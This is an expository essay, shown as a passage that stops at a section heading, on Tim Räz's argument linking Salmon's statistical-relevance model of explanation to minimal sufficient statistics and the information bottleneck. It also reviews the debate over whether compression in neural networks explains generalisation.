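# Tim Räz's "Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance"

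## What does Räz claim, and which model of explanation does he start from?

In *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (2022), Tim Räz argues that the statistical-relevance (SR) model of explanation can help people understand deep neural networks, the machine-learning systems behind most of modern AI. The philosopher Wesley Salmon published this model in 1971. Under it, one explains an outcome by listing every factor that changes its probability, and no others.

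Räz first revises Salmon's model and proves that the groups into which Salmon sorts cases are what statisticians call minimal sufficient statistics, the coarsest summaries of data that keep all the data's information about a quantity of interest. He then connects this result to neural networks through the information bottleneck, a theory according to which networks solve a looser version of the same summarising problem without being programmed to. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) had already tied Salmon's groups to both sufficient statistics and the bottleneck in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*. Räz uses this mathematical connection to ask what kind of explanation deep learning allows.

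Räz is a philosopher of science at the University of Bern, where he has worked on the interpretability of machine learning, the attempt to understand what models do and how. Some of his earlier papers are about the explanatory power of mathematics. The journal *Philosophy of Science* accepted this paper in October 2020. Räz deposited a preprint in the PhilSci-Archive on 4 November 2020, and the journal published the paper online on 31 January 2022.

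A deep network for classification takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function and sends its output to the next layer. "Deep" means that several layers lie between input and label. In training, an algorithm compares the network's labels with the correct ones on a set of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times.

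Users want a trained network to generalise, that is, to be accurate on data it did not see in training. The classic failure is overfitting, in which the model fits accidental features of the training examples, including noise, and then errs on new examples. According to traditional statistics, this risk grows with the number of adjustable parameters. Yet deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, and many of them generalise well. In a 2017 paper that Räz cites, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. Networks of this size can therefore memorise their training data, so something other than limited capacity must explain why they generalise when trained on real data.

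The University of Bern, describing a project on deep learning and philosophy of science, distinguishes two gaps: a lack of theory, since many mathematical properties of the networks are unknown, and a lack of interpretability, since people do not understand how the networks achieve their goals. Räz's paper is mostly about theory. Its philosophical question is what a theory would have to provide to count as an explanation.

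### Salmon's alternative to Hempel

When Salmon wrote, the standard view of scientific explanation was Carl Hempel's. Hempel took an explanation to be an argument whose premises state particular facts and at least one law, and whose conclusion is that the event occurred. The conclusion follows with certainty if the law is universal, but only with high probability if it is statistical. In Hempel's example of the statistical kind, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin and almost everyone who takes it recovers quickly. Hempel thought both kinds of argument provide understanding by giving their audience grounds for having expected the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that if recovery after penicillin were less likely than not, Hempel's view would give no explanation of Jones's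 recovery at all.

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, criticized Hempel's model with arguments that meet all of its conditions but explain nothing. Almost all colds clear up within a week after the patient takes vitamin C, so by Hempel's conditions the vitamin explains why Jones got over his cold. But colds clear up within a week without it too. The same problem arises when the conclusion is certain. Every man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills avoids pregnancy, but the pills have nothing to do with why Jones isn't pregnant. In both cases the conclusion was already highly probable, and the cited fact didn't change that probability.

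Salmon drew the moral that an explanation is not an argument. It is a collection of statistically relevant information, and it answers a question of the form "Why does this member of class $A$ have property $B$?" The answer has three components:

1. a homogeneous partition of $A$, which is a division into groups $C_1, \dots, C_n$ such that the probability of $B$ differs between groups and no further division changes it within a group;
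2. the probability of $B$ in each group, $P(B \mid A, C_i) = p_i$;
3. the group to which the case at hand belongs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's version also lists the prior probability, $P(B \mid A)$.

For example, suppose that a clinic has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have heart disease, that it records each patient's age, smoking habits and blood group, and that disease rates differ as follows.

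| Group | Patients | With heart disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 and smoking | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Over 60 or smoking, but not both | 400 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 400 | 20 | 0.05 |

Older non-smokers and younger smokers share a row because their risk is equal in this clinic, and Salmon requires different groups to have different probabilities. The table omits blood group because splitting any row by it would not change the probability of illness. The SR explanation of one patient's illness is the whole table together with the row that patient belongs to.

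The definition must limit what may divide a group, because otherwise "has heart disease" would split every row perfectly into people with and without the disease. Considering only a fixed list of recorded variables, as here, solves this problem, but homogeneity then holds only relative to that list. Adding a column for cholesterol, for example, might split all three rows. Salmon wanted groups that are homogeneous in fact, not just as far as anybody knows.

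### Improbable events and opposite outcomes

A young non-smoker in the bottom row may fall ill even though her probability of illness was 0.05, well below the clinic's average of 0.20. On the SR model, her row explains her illness, which many readers find hard to accept because the information in the row makes the illness more surprising.

Salmon thought it would be a "peculiar prejudice" to hold that only probable events have explanations. He imagined a game with two biased pennies, used equally often, one landing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A toss comes up heads, and it turns out that the player used the penny biased towards tails. This information lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon insisted that it explains the result. Improbable things happen with a certain frequency, and if the tosses of that penny really form a homogeneous group,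 there is nothing further to find out about why this one landed heads.

The bottom row contains 20 ill patients and 380 healthy ones, and the SR model gives the same information about each of them, so whatever explains why one patient is ill also explains why another is healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Salmon accepted this consequence too, while granting that many would find it unintuitive.

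Räz avoids both problems by no longer trying to explain single events. He drops the third component, the particular patient's row, and with it the question Salmon built the model to answer. The model now explains a relation between variables, in this example how heart disease depends on age and smoking across the clinic. It therefore doesn't have to explain improbable events or give opposite outcomes the same explanation.

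This is a retreat, though probably a wise one, and it leaves a patient's question "why me?" unanswered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar move for quantum mechanics, where one could say that the theory explains the probabilities of radioactive decays and not the decays themselves. Since those probabilities follow from the theory by ordinary deduction, it is unclear whether a special model of statistical explanation is still needed. Räz has a reply available, because a homogeneous partition gives the probabilities and also shows which differences between patients matter to the outcome. Deducing the probabilities alone would not show that.

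A related dispute concerns how to measure the strength of such an explanation. James Greeno, a contributor to Salmon's 1971 volume, proposed transmitted information, the number of bits by which knowing the explanatory variables reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In *On an Information-Theoretic Model of Explanation* (1987), the philosopher James Woodward objected that explanatory power should not depend on how often the various initial conditions occur, as Greeno's measure does. In the clinic above, the measure is about 0.12 bits. If every risk stays the same but the mix of patients changes, so that 20 are older smokers, 40 have one of the two risk factors and 940 have neither, it falls to about 0.03 bits, even though age and smoking matter to each patient exactly as much as before. The information bottleneck relies on the same quantity, so the objection also applies to the second half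 of Räz's argument, and dropping single events does not answer it.

### Correlation without causes

A more serious complaint is that the SR model does not identify causes, a problem Salmon had seen. In one of his examples, the two leading actors of a company eat the same spoiled food and fall ill, and the theatre cancels the performance. The cancellation is statistically relevant to the illness, because anyone who hears of it has more reason to think that the actors are ill, but it does not explain the illness.

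Salmon's remedy was a rule about "screening off". One factor screens off another if, once the first is known, the second makes no further difference to the probability of the outcome. He wanted the meal to screen off the cancellation. Salmon admitted that in ordinary data it does not quite do so, because not everyone who eats bad food gets sick, so the cancellation is still extra evidence of illness. He therefore appealed to experiment. If the theatre hired understudies who never ate with the cast, or cancelled shows at whim, the link between cancellation and illness would disappear. Shalizi, in *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, a 2022 review of Salmon's book, points out that this step has no counterpart in Salmon's formalism, which does not distinguish the probability of an outcome when one observes a factor from its probability when one sets the factor oneself. Later researchers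 built the causal version, which groups two cases together if setting the variables to either combination of values would give the outcome the same probability. The resulting groups are usually coarser than Salmon's.

No more sophisticated rule about probabilities would close the gap in general, because different causal structures can produce the same pattern of correlations. If $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $C$, then $A$ and $C$ are correlated, but the correlation vanishes once $B$ is known. The same pattern appears if $B$ causes both $A$ and $C$. In 1971 Salmon wrote that he would have serious misgivings about his view if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms, and by his 1984 book he had changed his mind. Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, describes the new position as having two stages. One first collects the statistical relations, then gives a causal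 account of why they hold. On this view, only the causal account explains, and the statistical relations serve as evidence for it.

Räz answers with explanatory pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of explanation, and holds that one that cites no causes may still give understanding. Some of the best support for this comes from the critics. In the same discussion of Salmon's book, Woodward observes that special relativity explains why moving clocks run slow by the geometry of spacetime, not by any force acting on the clocks. Physicists likewise explain how a gas behaves without following a single molecule through its collisions. The turn to causes did not settle everything for Salmon himself, either. Hitchcock, in *Discussion: Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995), argues that a network of causal processes and interactions does not contain enough information to identify which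 factors are relevant to an outcome. Salmon's counterexamples to Hempel had been about this same issue of relevance.

Pluralism allows some explanations to be non-causal, but Räz still needs a positive reason to count this as an explanation.

### "General, mathematical, and subcausal"

Räz calls this kind of explanation general, mathematical and subcausal. It is general because it concerns relations between variables rather than particular events. It is mathematical because it explains by means of a mathematical structure, a partition fixed by a probability distribution, and because theorems establish that structure's properties. "Subcausal" is his word for information that is too weak to identify causes. The clinic's table is an example. Smoking may well cause heart disease there, but a third factor that leads people both to smoke and to fall ill could produce the same numbers.

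Räz's positive reason draws on an analogy with what Christopher Pincock, in *Abstract explanations in science* (2015), called abstract explanations. These appeal to something more abstract than the thing they explain. The problem of the bridges of Königsberg, the subject of an earlier paper by Räz, is an example. The city had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Such a walk exists if and only if the land is all connected and at most two of its pieces have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four did. This necessary and sufficient condition depends only on the pattern of connections, and it explains every walker's failure without tracing anyone's route. Räz thinks a homogeneous partition does something similar for statistical relations, as a statistical analogue of necessary and sufficient conditions.

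The phrase "statistical analogue" is Salmon's, but he applied it more narrowly. His example was paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis that only a small share of those infected develop. He wrote that if doctors found a trait present in almost every patient who develops paresis and absent in almost every patient who escapes it, the trait would be the statistical analogue of a necessary and sufficient condition. Most homogeneous partitions separate cases far less cleanly. In the clinic example, half of the patients in the worst row are healthy. Image classification comes closer to Salmon's case, since a clear photograph leaves little doubt about whether it shows a cat or a dog. But the partition is then almost trivial, because it consists of the cat pictures and the dog pictures, and learning that a picture belongs with the cat pictures does little to explain why "cat" is the right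 label.

This leads to the worry that such a partition tells us how to bet but explains nothing. Salmon almost invited this worry when he was asked what made his account an account of explanation. He replied that whoever has the partition knows "which ones to bet on, which to bet against, and at what odds", and wondered what more one could want.

However, the partition contains more than a bettor needs. Someone betting on heart disease will do exactly as well with a table that also splits every row by blood group as with the three-row table. Salmon's definition rules out such irrelevant distinctions, for the same reason that he excluded the vitamin C and the birth control pills, so the three-row table also shows that blood group makes no difference. This is a modest piece of understanding, and it is Räz's best reason for calling the partition explanatory.

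The condition that explains why the Königsberg walk is impossible also predicts that removing one bridge would make it possible. The table lacks this kind of information about the effects of a change. In *Explanatory abstractions*, Jansson and Saatsi (2019) reject the idea that abstraction explains in some special way, and argue that abstract explanations have much in common with causal ones that depend on what would have happened otherwise. If they are right, the analogy with Pincock helps Räz less than it seems to. Suppose the clinic had recorded nicotine-stained fingers instead of smoking, and that the two always went together. The partition and the odds would be the same, but scrubbing a patient's hands would not lower his risk.

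## Why do Salmon's groups match a standard tool of statistics?

The clinic's three-row table kept everything that made a difference to the risk of heart disease and left out blood group, which didn't. Räz proves that, for discrete variables, partitions of this kind are exactly the minimal sufficient statistics.

### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any function of the data. For ten tosses of a coin, the number of heads is a statistic, and so are the result of the first toss and the complete sequence. Every statistic sorts the possible data into groups with the same value. The number of heads sorts the 1,024 possible sequences into eleven groups. Only the grouping matters here, so one can treat a statistic and its partition of the data as the same thing.

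Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency in the 1920s for estimating an unknown parameter, such as the bias of a coin. Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators*, restate his definition: a statistic is sufficient for a parameter if, given the statistic's value, the distribution of the full sample does not depend on the parameter. The number of heads is sufficient for the coin's bias because, given seven heads in ten tosses, all 120 possible orders are equally likely whatever the bias. Someone who knew only the number of heads could shuffle seven heads and three tails at random and get a sequence as informative about the bias as the real one.

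Räz's $Y$ is an outcome with a probability distribution of its own, such as a patient's illness or a picture's label. Adapting the definition is easy. A statistic $T$ of the data $X$ is sufficient for $Y$ if, for every value $x$ that has positive probability and every outcome $y$,

$$P(Y=y \mid X=x) = P(Y=y \mid T=T(x)).$$

This means that someone who knows only the group can predict $Y$ as well as someone who knows the whole record. Salmon would say that the group screens off the rest of the record from the outcome. Bayesian statisticians, who assign probability distributions to parameters as well as to data, use a definition of this form. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) notes that this definition agrees with Fisher's whenever the parameter has finitely many dimensions.

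The complete record is always a sufficient statistic, but it summarises nothing. A sufficient statistic is minimal if the value of any other sufficient statistic determines its value. Each group formed by any other sufficient statistic therefore lies entirely inside one of the groups formed by the minimal one.

### An example with four records

Mutual information measures how much a summary keeps. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

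$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the entropy $H(Y)$ minus the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Greeno called this transmitted information. Summarising a record $X$ as $T$ cannot add information about $Y$, so $I(T;Y)$ is never greater than $I(X;Y)$, and the two are equal exactly when $T$ is sufficient.

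Suppose that a record states only whether a patient smokes and whether the patient is left- or right-handed, and that the four possible records are equally common. Smokers have a certain condition with probability 0.20 and everyone else with probability 0.05, regardless of handedness. Overall the probability is 0.125, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.544 bits. Among smokers the uncertainty is 0.722 bits and among the others 0.286, for an average of 0.504. The record therefore carries about 0.039 bits about the condition. (Learning that a patient smokes actually makes the outcome more uncertain. Only on average does the record help.)

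There are fifteen ways to sort four records into groups. Five of them show what is at stake.

| Grouping | Groups | Bits needed to store the group | Bits kept about the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record separate | 4 | 2 | 0.039 |
| Smokers split by handedness, others together | 3 | 1.5 | 0.039 |
| Smokers and others | 2 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Left- and right-handed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone together | 1 | 0 | 0 |

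A grouping is sufficient if it never puts a smoker together with a non-smoker. Four of the fifteen groupings are sufficient: the first three rows of the table and the grouping that splits only the non-smokers by handedness. The coarsest of the four, which has one group for smokers and one for non-smokers, is also Salmon's homogeneous partition. It reduces the storage from 2 bits to 1 without losing any information about the condition.

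### The proof

Salmon required that groups differ in the probability of a single property $B$, which a case either has or lacks. When $Y$ can take more than two values, Räz takes this to mean that at least one value of $Y$ has different probabilities in the two groups.

Salmon's model would fail under a stricter reading that required every probability to differ between groups, because some populations would then have no homogeneous partition. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally likely to have flu, but one is more likely to have a cold and the other more likely to have pneumonia. They cannot share a group, because dividing it would change the probabilities of a cold and of pneumonia. On the stricter reading, they could not be in separate groups either, because their probabilities of flu are the same.

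To show that a homogeneous partition is a minimal sufficient statistic, let $T(x)$ be the group that contains $x$. The probability of $y$ in a group is an average of $P(y \mid x)$ over the group's members. Since no further division changes the probability, all the members have the same $P(y \mid x)$, and the average equals that common value. So $T$ is sufficient. Now take any other sufficient statistic $S$ and two records $x$ and $x'$ to which $S$ gives the same value. Because $S$ is sufficient,

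$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid S(x)) = P(y \mid S(x')) = P(y \mid x')$$

for every $y$. If $x$ and $x'$ lay in different groups of the homogeneous partition, at least one of these probabilities would differ, so they must lie in the same group. The value of $S$ therefore fixes the value of $T$, which is what minimality requires.

The converse starts from a minimal sufficient statistic $T$. Because $T$ is sufficient, all records in one of its groups have the same outcome probabilities, so dividing the group further doesn't change them. Different groups must also have different probabilities. If two groups had the same probability for every value of $Y$, one could merge them without losing any information about $Y$, so the merged statistic would still be sufficient. But $T$ would not be a function of the merged statistic, which no longer distinguishes the two groups. This contradicts the minimality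 of $T$, which requires $T$ to be a function of every sufficient statistic.

Both arguments use a simple rule that puts two records in the same group exactly when each outcome is equally probable given either record. For discrete variables, this rule always produces a single partition, apart from the names of the groups and the placement of any records with probability zero. Salmon's model requires this uniqueness because if several homogeneous partitions could exist for the same variables, an SR explanation would depend on an arbitrary choice between them.

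The recipe doesn't depend on how common each record is, so Woodward's objection to frequency-dependent measures doesn't affect the equivalence between Salmon's groups and minimal sufficient statistics.

Räz acknowledges that his result is close to a theorem by the statisticians Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé. Their criterion puts two samples in the same group when the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on the parameter. With an outcome $Y$ in place of the parameter, two records $x$ and $x'$ belong together when $P(x \mid y)$ is the same multiple of $P(x' \mid y)$ for every $y$. By Bayes' rule, $P(y \mid x)$ is then also a constant multiple of $P(y \mid x')$. Each set of probabilities adds up to one, so the constant must be one, and the two records give every outcome the same probability. The theorem and Salmon's definition therefore produce the same groups, and Räz's proof would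 hardly surprise a statistician. The result is interesting because Salmon arrived at these groups by asking what an explanation is.

### Who found the connection first?

Shalizi and Crutchfield had made the same identification two decades earlier, in a brief note circulated in June 2000 and published in 2002. They came to it from computational mechanics, a theory of how to build the simplest model that predicts a process as well as possible. For a system whose output depends only on its current input, they put two inputs in the same "causal state" if each output has the same probability under both. They stated that no other partition of the inputs leaves less uncertainty about the output, and that any partition that does equally well takes at least as many bits to store.

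They then observed that Salmon's statistical relevance basis, his name for the groups, is "identical in its essentials" with these states and forms the minimal sufficient partition. They added that the information bottleneck should yield the same groups in the limit where it may not lose any information about the output. As far as they knew, nobody had noticed the connection between Salmon's work and sufficient statistics before.

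The note said proofs would appear elsewhere. The third chapter of Shalizi's doctoral thesis, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, is about systems of this kind, which he calls memoryless transducers, and proves that the causal states are optimal and unique. This covers the mathematical substance of Räz's equivalence and goes further, since Räz's proof does not need any measure of storage.

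Shalizi and Moore also draw on Salmon in *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper on the foundations of thermodynamics. They group the possible histories of a physical system by the futures they make probable, and describe this as applying Salmon's relevance basis to processes that unfold in time. They argue that the macrostates of physics are groups of this kind. For instance, near equilibrium, the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas predict their own future values as well as any longer record of past measurements would. Shalizi and Moore began the paper in July 2000, but it did not appear in *Foundations of Physics* until 2024.

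This example helps Räz more than the clinic example does. Critics may doubt that a table of disease rates explains anything, but few physicists would doubt that a description in terms of pressure and temperature does. However, thermodynamics also has laws that relate these quantities, and much of the explanation may come from those laws.

Räz does not cite Shalizi and Crutchfield's note. He carefully claims only that the philosophical literature had not noticed the link, but readers could easily think the equivalence itself is new. He adds an elementary proof in Salmon's own terms, without computational mechanics, and an argument about what the result means for explanation. Shalizi and Crutchfield wanted good predictive variables and did not ask whether finding them explains anything. They also wrote long before anyone applied the bottleneck to deep networks.

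Shalizi and Crutchfield define the groups the same way Räz does but call them causal states, while Räz calls the information in them subcausal. Shalizi and Moore justify the causal label partly by the groups' screening-off property, which philosophers had long connected with causation. Räz's word is more accurate, because different causal structures can produce the same pattern of screening off.

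### Can a summary of bad data explain anything?

A sufficient statistic compresses data, so one could object that compressing bad data explains nothing. Suppose a misprinted form leads the clinic to miss the condition in half of the left-handed smokers who have it. The recorded rate for left-handed smokers falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the homogeneous partition now has three groups instead of two, which makes handedness appear to matter to a smoker's risk. The proof applies equally to faulty and accurate records.

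Räz can accept all this, because on his account the model explains a relation between two given variables. In the faulty records, handedness does make a difference to whether a smoker has a recorded diagnosis, and the partition correctly reflects this. The mistake is to read the partition as an explanation of illness. Hempel's model has the same weakness, since a valid argument from false premises explains nothing. So the equivalence shows which distinctions matter under a given probability distribution, and people must find out by other means whether that distribution describes what they care about.

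This seems right, but data can also be bad because there is too little of it. Suppose the forms are accurate and the clinic has 100 patients with each of the four records. It might find the condition in 22 of the left-handed smokers, 18 of the right-handed smokers, 6 of one group of non-smokers and 4 of the other. Every record has a different observed rate, so the homogeneous partition of the sample has four groups and compresses nothing, which is a small case of overfitting. The useful partition is that of the true distribution, which nobody observes directly, and the equivalence proof doesn't show how to find that partition from a sample.

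### The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem

Another reason Räz gives for thinking that exact minimal sufficient statistics are of limited use is the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s. He uses it to motivate his move to the information bottleneck, a method for finding approximate summaries.

The theorem is about estimating a parameter $\theta$ from a growing sample of independent draws. The number of heads is a single number however often one tosses the coin, and the theorem settles when a summary of fixed size can be sufficient in this way. Under certain regularity conditions, as Gayen and Kumar explain, it exists if and only if the possible distributions form an exponential family, which means that one can write them as

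$$p_\theta(x) = Z(\theta)\exp\left[h(x) + w(\theta)^{\top} f(x)\right].$$

Here the data interact with the parameter only through $f(x)$, a fixed list of functions. Multiplying the probabilities of independent draws adds the exponents, so one needs only the sums of these functions over the sample. For example, one can estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from the sum of the observations, the sum of their squares and the number of observations. Gayen and Kumar note that one needs the entire sample to estimate the centre and spread of a Student distribution, which resembles the normal but produces extreme values more often.

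The theorem applies only when the range of possible observations does not depend on the parameter. Draws that are uniform between zero and an unknown maximum violate this condition. The largest observation is sufficient for that maximum at any sample size, yet these distributions are not an exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that the statistician Harold Jeffreys omitted this condition when he stated the theorem, which makes the uniform distribution a counterexample to his version.

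Classifying pictures is a different problem from the one the theorem addresses. The unknown quantity is a label from a finite list, whereas Gayen and Kumar's statement of the theorem assumes a parameter that varies continuously. The data are a single picture, and no sample grows. In this setting a minimal sufficient statistic of fixed size always exists, whatever the distribution. It is the list of probabilities

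$$\big(P(y_1 \mid x), \dots, P(y_k \mid x)\big),$$

because two pictures share this list exactly when they belong to the same homogeneous group. With 1,000 labels the list has 1,000 entries, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Classification networks usually output a list of just this form. A network that got every probability exactly right would be computing a minimal sufficient statistic.

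The theorem could apply if one took the whole training set as the sample and the network's weights as the parameter. It would then suggest that no summary of fixed size can generally replace the training set for estimating the weights. But Räz's argument is about summarising each input, and the theorem does not show that exact minimal sufficient statistics are useless for that purpose.

Salmon's groups are hard to use for other reasons. One is that nobody knows $P(Y \mid x)$ for photographs. The network is meant to estimate it, so an engineer would have to solve that problem before she could group pictures by their label probabilities.

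The other is that the probabilities may differ, if only slightly, for every input. Suppose that left-handed smokers had a risk of 0.2001 instead of 0.20. The homogeneous partition would then need three groups, and storing the group would take 1.5 bits instead of 1, but the record-keeper would gain less than a hundred-millionth of a bit about the condition. With photographs, one picture might be a cat with probability 0.9731 and the next with probability 0.9732. Every picture could then end up in its own group, and the coarsest sufficient summary would be as detailed as the data. Anyone who wants a usable summary then has to give up a little information, and needs a rule for how much to give up for a given amount of compression.

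## Does compressing the input explain why neural networks work on new data?

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed such a rule, the information bottleneck. The problem is to find a summary $T$ of the data $X$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

$I(X;T)$ is the number of bits the summary keeps about the record, and $I(T;Y)$ is the number of bits it gives about the outcome. The goal is a low $I(X;T)$ and a high $I(T;Y)$. The number $\beta$ is how many bits one is willing to store to gain one bit about the outcome.

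In the earlier example of four records, smokers have a risk of 0.20 and everyone else has a risk of 0.05. Putting everyone in one group uses no bits and gives no information, so it scores 0. Separating smokers from the others scores $1 - 0.039\beta$, and keeping all four records apart scores $2 - 0.039\beta$. The single group has the lowest score when $\beta$ is small, and the two groups have the lowest score once $\beta$ exceeds about 25. The four groups never have the lowest score, because they use one more bit than the two groups and give the same information. For the left-handed smokers whose risk was 0.2001, a separate group would add half a bit and lower the score only if $\beta$ were above roughly 90 million.

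The bottleneck also allows "soft" partitions, in which a record has a probability $P(T \mid X)$ of being assigned to each group. Suppose each smoker goes to group A with probability 0.8 and to group B otherwise, and each non-smoker does the reverse. This partition keeps 0.278 bits of information about the input and 0.0136 bits about the outcome, so it scores better than a single group once $\beta$ exceeds about 20. Soft partitions can therefore change the value of $\beta$ above which keeping some information is better than keeping none.

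The best soft partitions satisfy

$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{P(t)}{Z(x,\beta)}\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D[P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P(y \mid t)]\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A record is thus likely to land in a group whose outcome probabilities resemble its own. This is Salmon's criterion with some tolerance, and the tolerance shrinks as $\beta$ grows. In the limit, losing any information about $Y$ costs too much, so the summary must be sufficient. Among sufficient summaries the storage cost then favours the smallest, which is the minimal sufficient statistic.

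The trade-off is less interesting when the input settles the label, as a clear photograph nearly does, because each bit about the label then takes exactly one bit of storage. The best choice is to keep nothing if $\beta$ is below 1 and the whole label if it is above 1. *Caveats for information bottleneck* (2018) shows that similar problems arise when the input almost settles the label.

### The two-phase experiment

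To apply the bottleneck to a network, one treats each hidden layer (a layer between input and output) as a summary $T$ of the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the idea on a small artificial task in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Each input assigned a binary value to each of twelve points on a sphere, which gives 4,096 possible patterns. The yes-or-no label depended, almost without noise, on a property that stays the same when one rotates the sphere. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups. These are the minimal sufficient partition for the task, so Salmon's groups were known in advance, which is rare in this field.

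The networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from twelve neurons to two. Each neuron used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. They repeated the training 50 times with different random starting weights.

For the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. $I(X;T)$ then fell over a much longer phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of the training algorithm, which estimates each adjustment from a small batch of examples. They also calculated the best possible trade-offs for the task and found the trained layers on or very near them. They believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting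 in deep learning. But when they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the layers lost information about the label during the compression phase, and they attributed the overfitting in that case largely to compression.

Räz inferred from this work that the compression phase partly explains generalisation, but warned that the question was unsettled. Three separate claims are involved: that networks compress their inputs, that compression causes them to generalise, and that trained layers lie near the bottleneck optimum. Räz's equivalence proof depends on none of them. His explanation of generalisation depends on the second, and his comparison between networks and Salmon's model depends on the third, because only layers near the optimum (and at a large $\beta$) approximate a homogeneous partition. Showing that networks compress isn't enough to support either the explanation or the comparison,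 since a network might discard the wrong information.

### The challenge from Saxe and colleagues

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues presented their criticism at a conference in 2018 and published it in 2019 as *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reran the original experiment and found the same two phases. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, a far more commonly used function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. They also found no compression with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, or in purely linear networks. Softsign, which flattens at both ends like tanh but more slowly, gave modest compression. Tanh and ReLU networks differed in the same way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

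Their explanation starts from the shape of tanh, which flattens near −1 and 1. Weights usually grow during training, which pushes more of a neuron's outputs towards these limits and into the two outermost bins. In a model with a single hidden neuron, the measured information then drops to about one bit, even though the outputs within each bin still differ. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, the compression vanished from most layers of the same kind of tanh network. I find it hard to see that compression as anything but an effect of the bins.

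They tested the proposed mechanism by training on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness from each adjustment, and tanh networks still compressed just as much. Compression also did not reliably accompany generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed but still overfitted, while linear networks, which never compressed, generalised well in one setting and badly in another.

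According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Tishby and his co-author replied on the paper's online review forum that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers. Later work suggests that both sides had generalised too far. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell adapted the bins to each network's outputs. They found that only some ReLU networks compressed, but that several other activation functions that do not flatten at both ends, such as ELU and Swish, also produced compression.

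### Why the estimates disagree

In most of these networks, the true value of $I(X;T)$ is either infinite or constant. If a neuron triples its input, anyone who knows its exact output can divide by three and recover every digit of the input, and a real number has infinitely many digits. Amjad and Geiger proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) that $I(X;T)$ is infinite in deterministic networks with continuous inputs and any of the standard activation functions.

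If the list of inputs is finite, the information is finite too, but it usually doesn't change during training. Different inputs almost always produce at least slightly different outputs, so a layer's exact outputs identify the input. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, the information is therefore 12 bits before and after training. When Saxe and colleagues measured it at the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training.

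To see any compression, a researcher must therefore blur the outputs by binning them or adding noise, and the network itself does neither. As a result, Saxe and colleagues point out, halving the weights in one layer of a linear network and doubling them in the next changes the estimated information, even though the network computes the same function and generalises equally well. This makes the estimated information a poor candidate for explaining why the network generalises.

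One way around the problem is to study networks whose outputs really are discrete. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in which each neuron could take only 256 values, so they needed no further binning. On the 2017 task, the last hidden layer compressed in tanh networks and no hidden layer compressed in ReLU networks, although the output layer compressed in both. On MNIST, they found small compression phases in a ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons, but it reached only about 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95 per cent, and the information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum, so by this measure those layers were far from a compressed optimum.

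Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, allowed each neuron only two values. They also found that 10,000 test pictures are enough to reliably estimate the information in a layer of about ten binary neurons, and that many earlier studies had used layers far too wide for their data. A layer of eight neurons with 256 values each could require around $10^{35}$ samples. This objection applies to Lorenzen and colleagues' results on MNIST but not to those on the artificial task, where the 4,096 patterns are the entire population.

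Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets. In a large majority of experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25 per cent below its peak. So compression occurs in some networks where the information is finite and the estimates are mostly sound. But the information often peaked at the very start of training, which doesn't match the original story of fitting followed by compression.

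### Does compression help?

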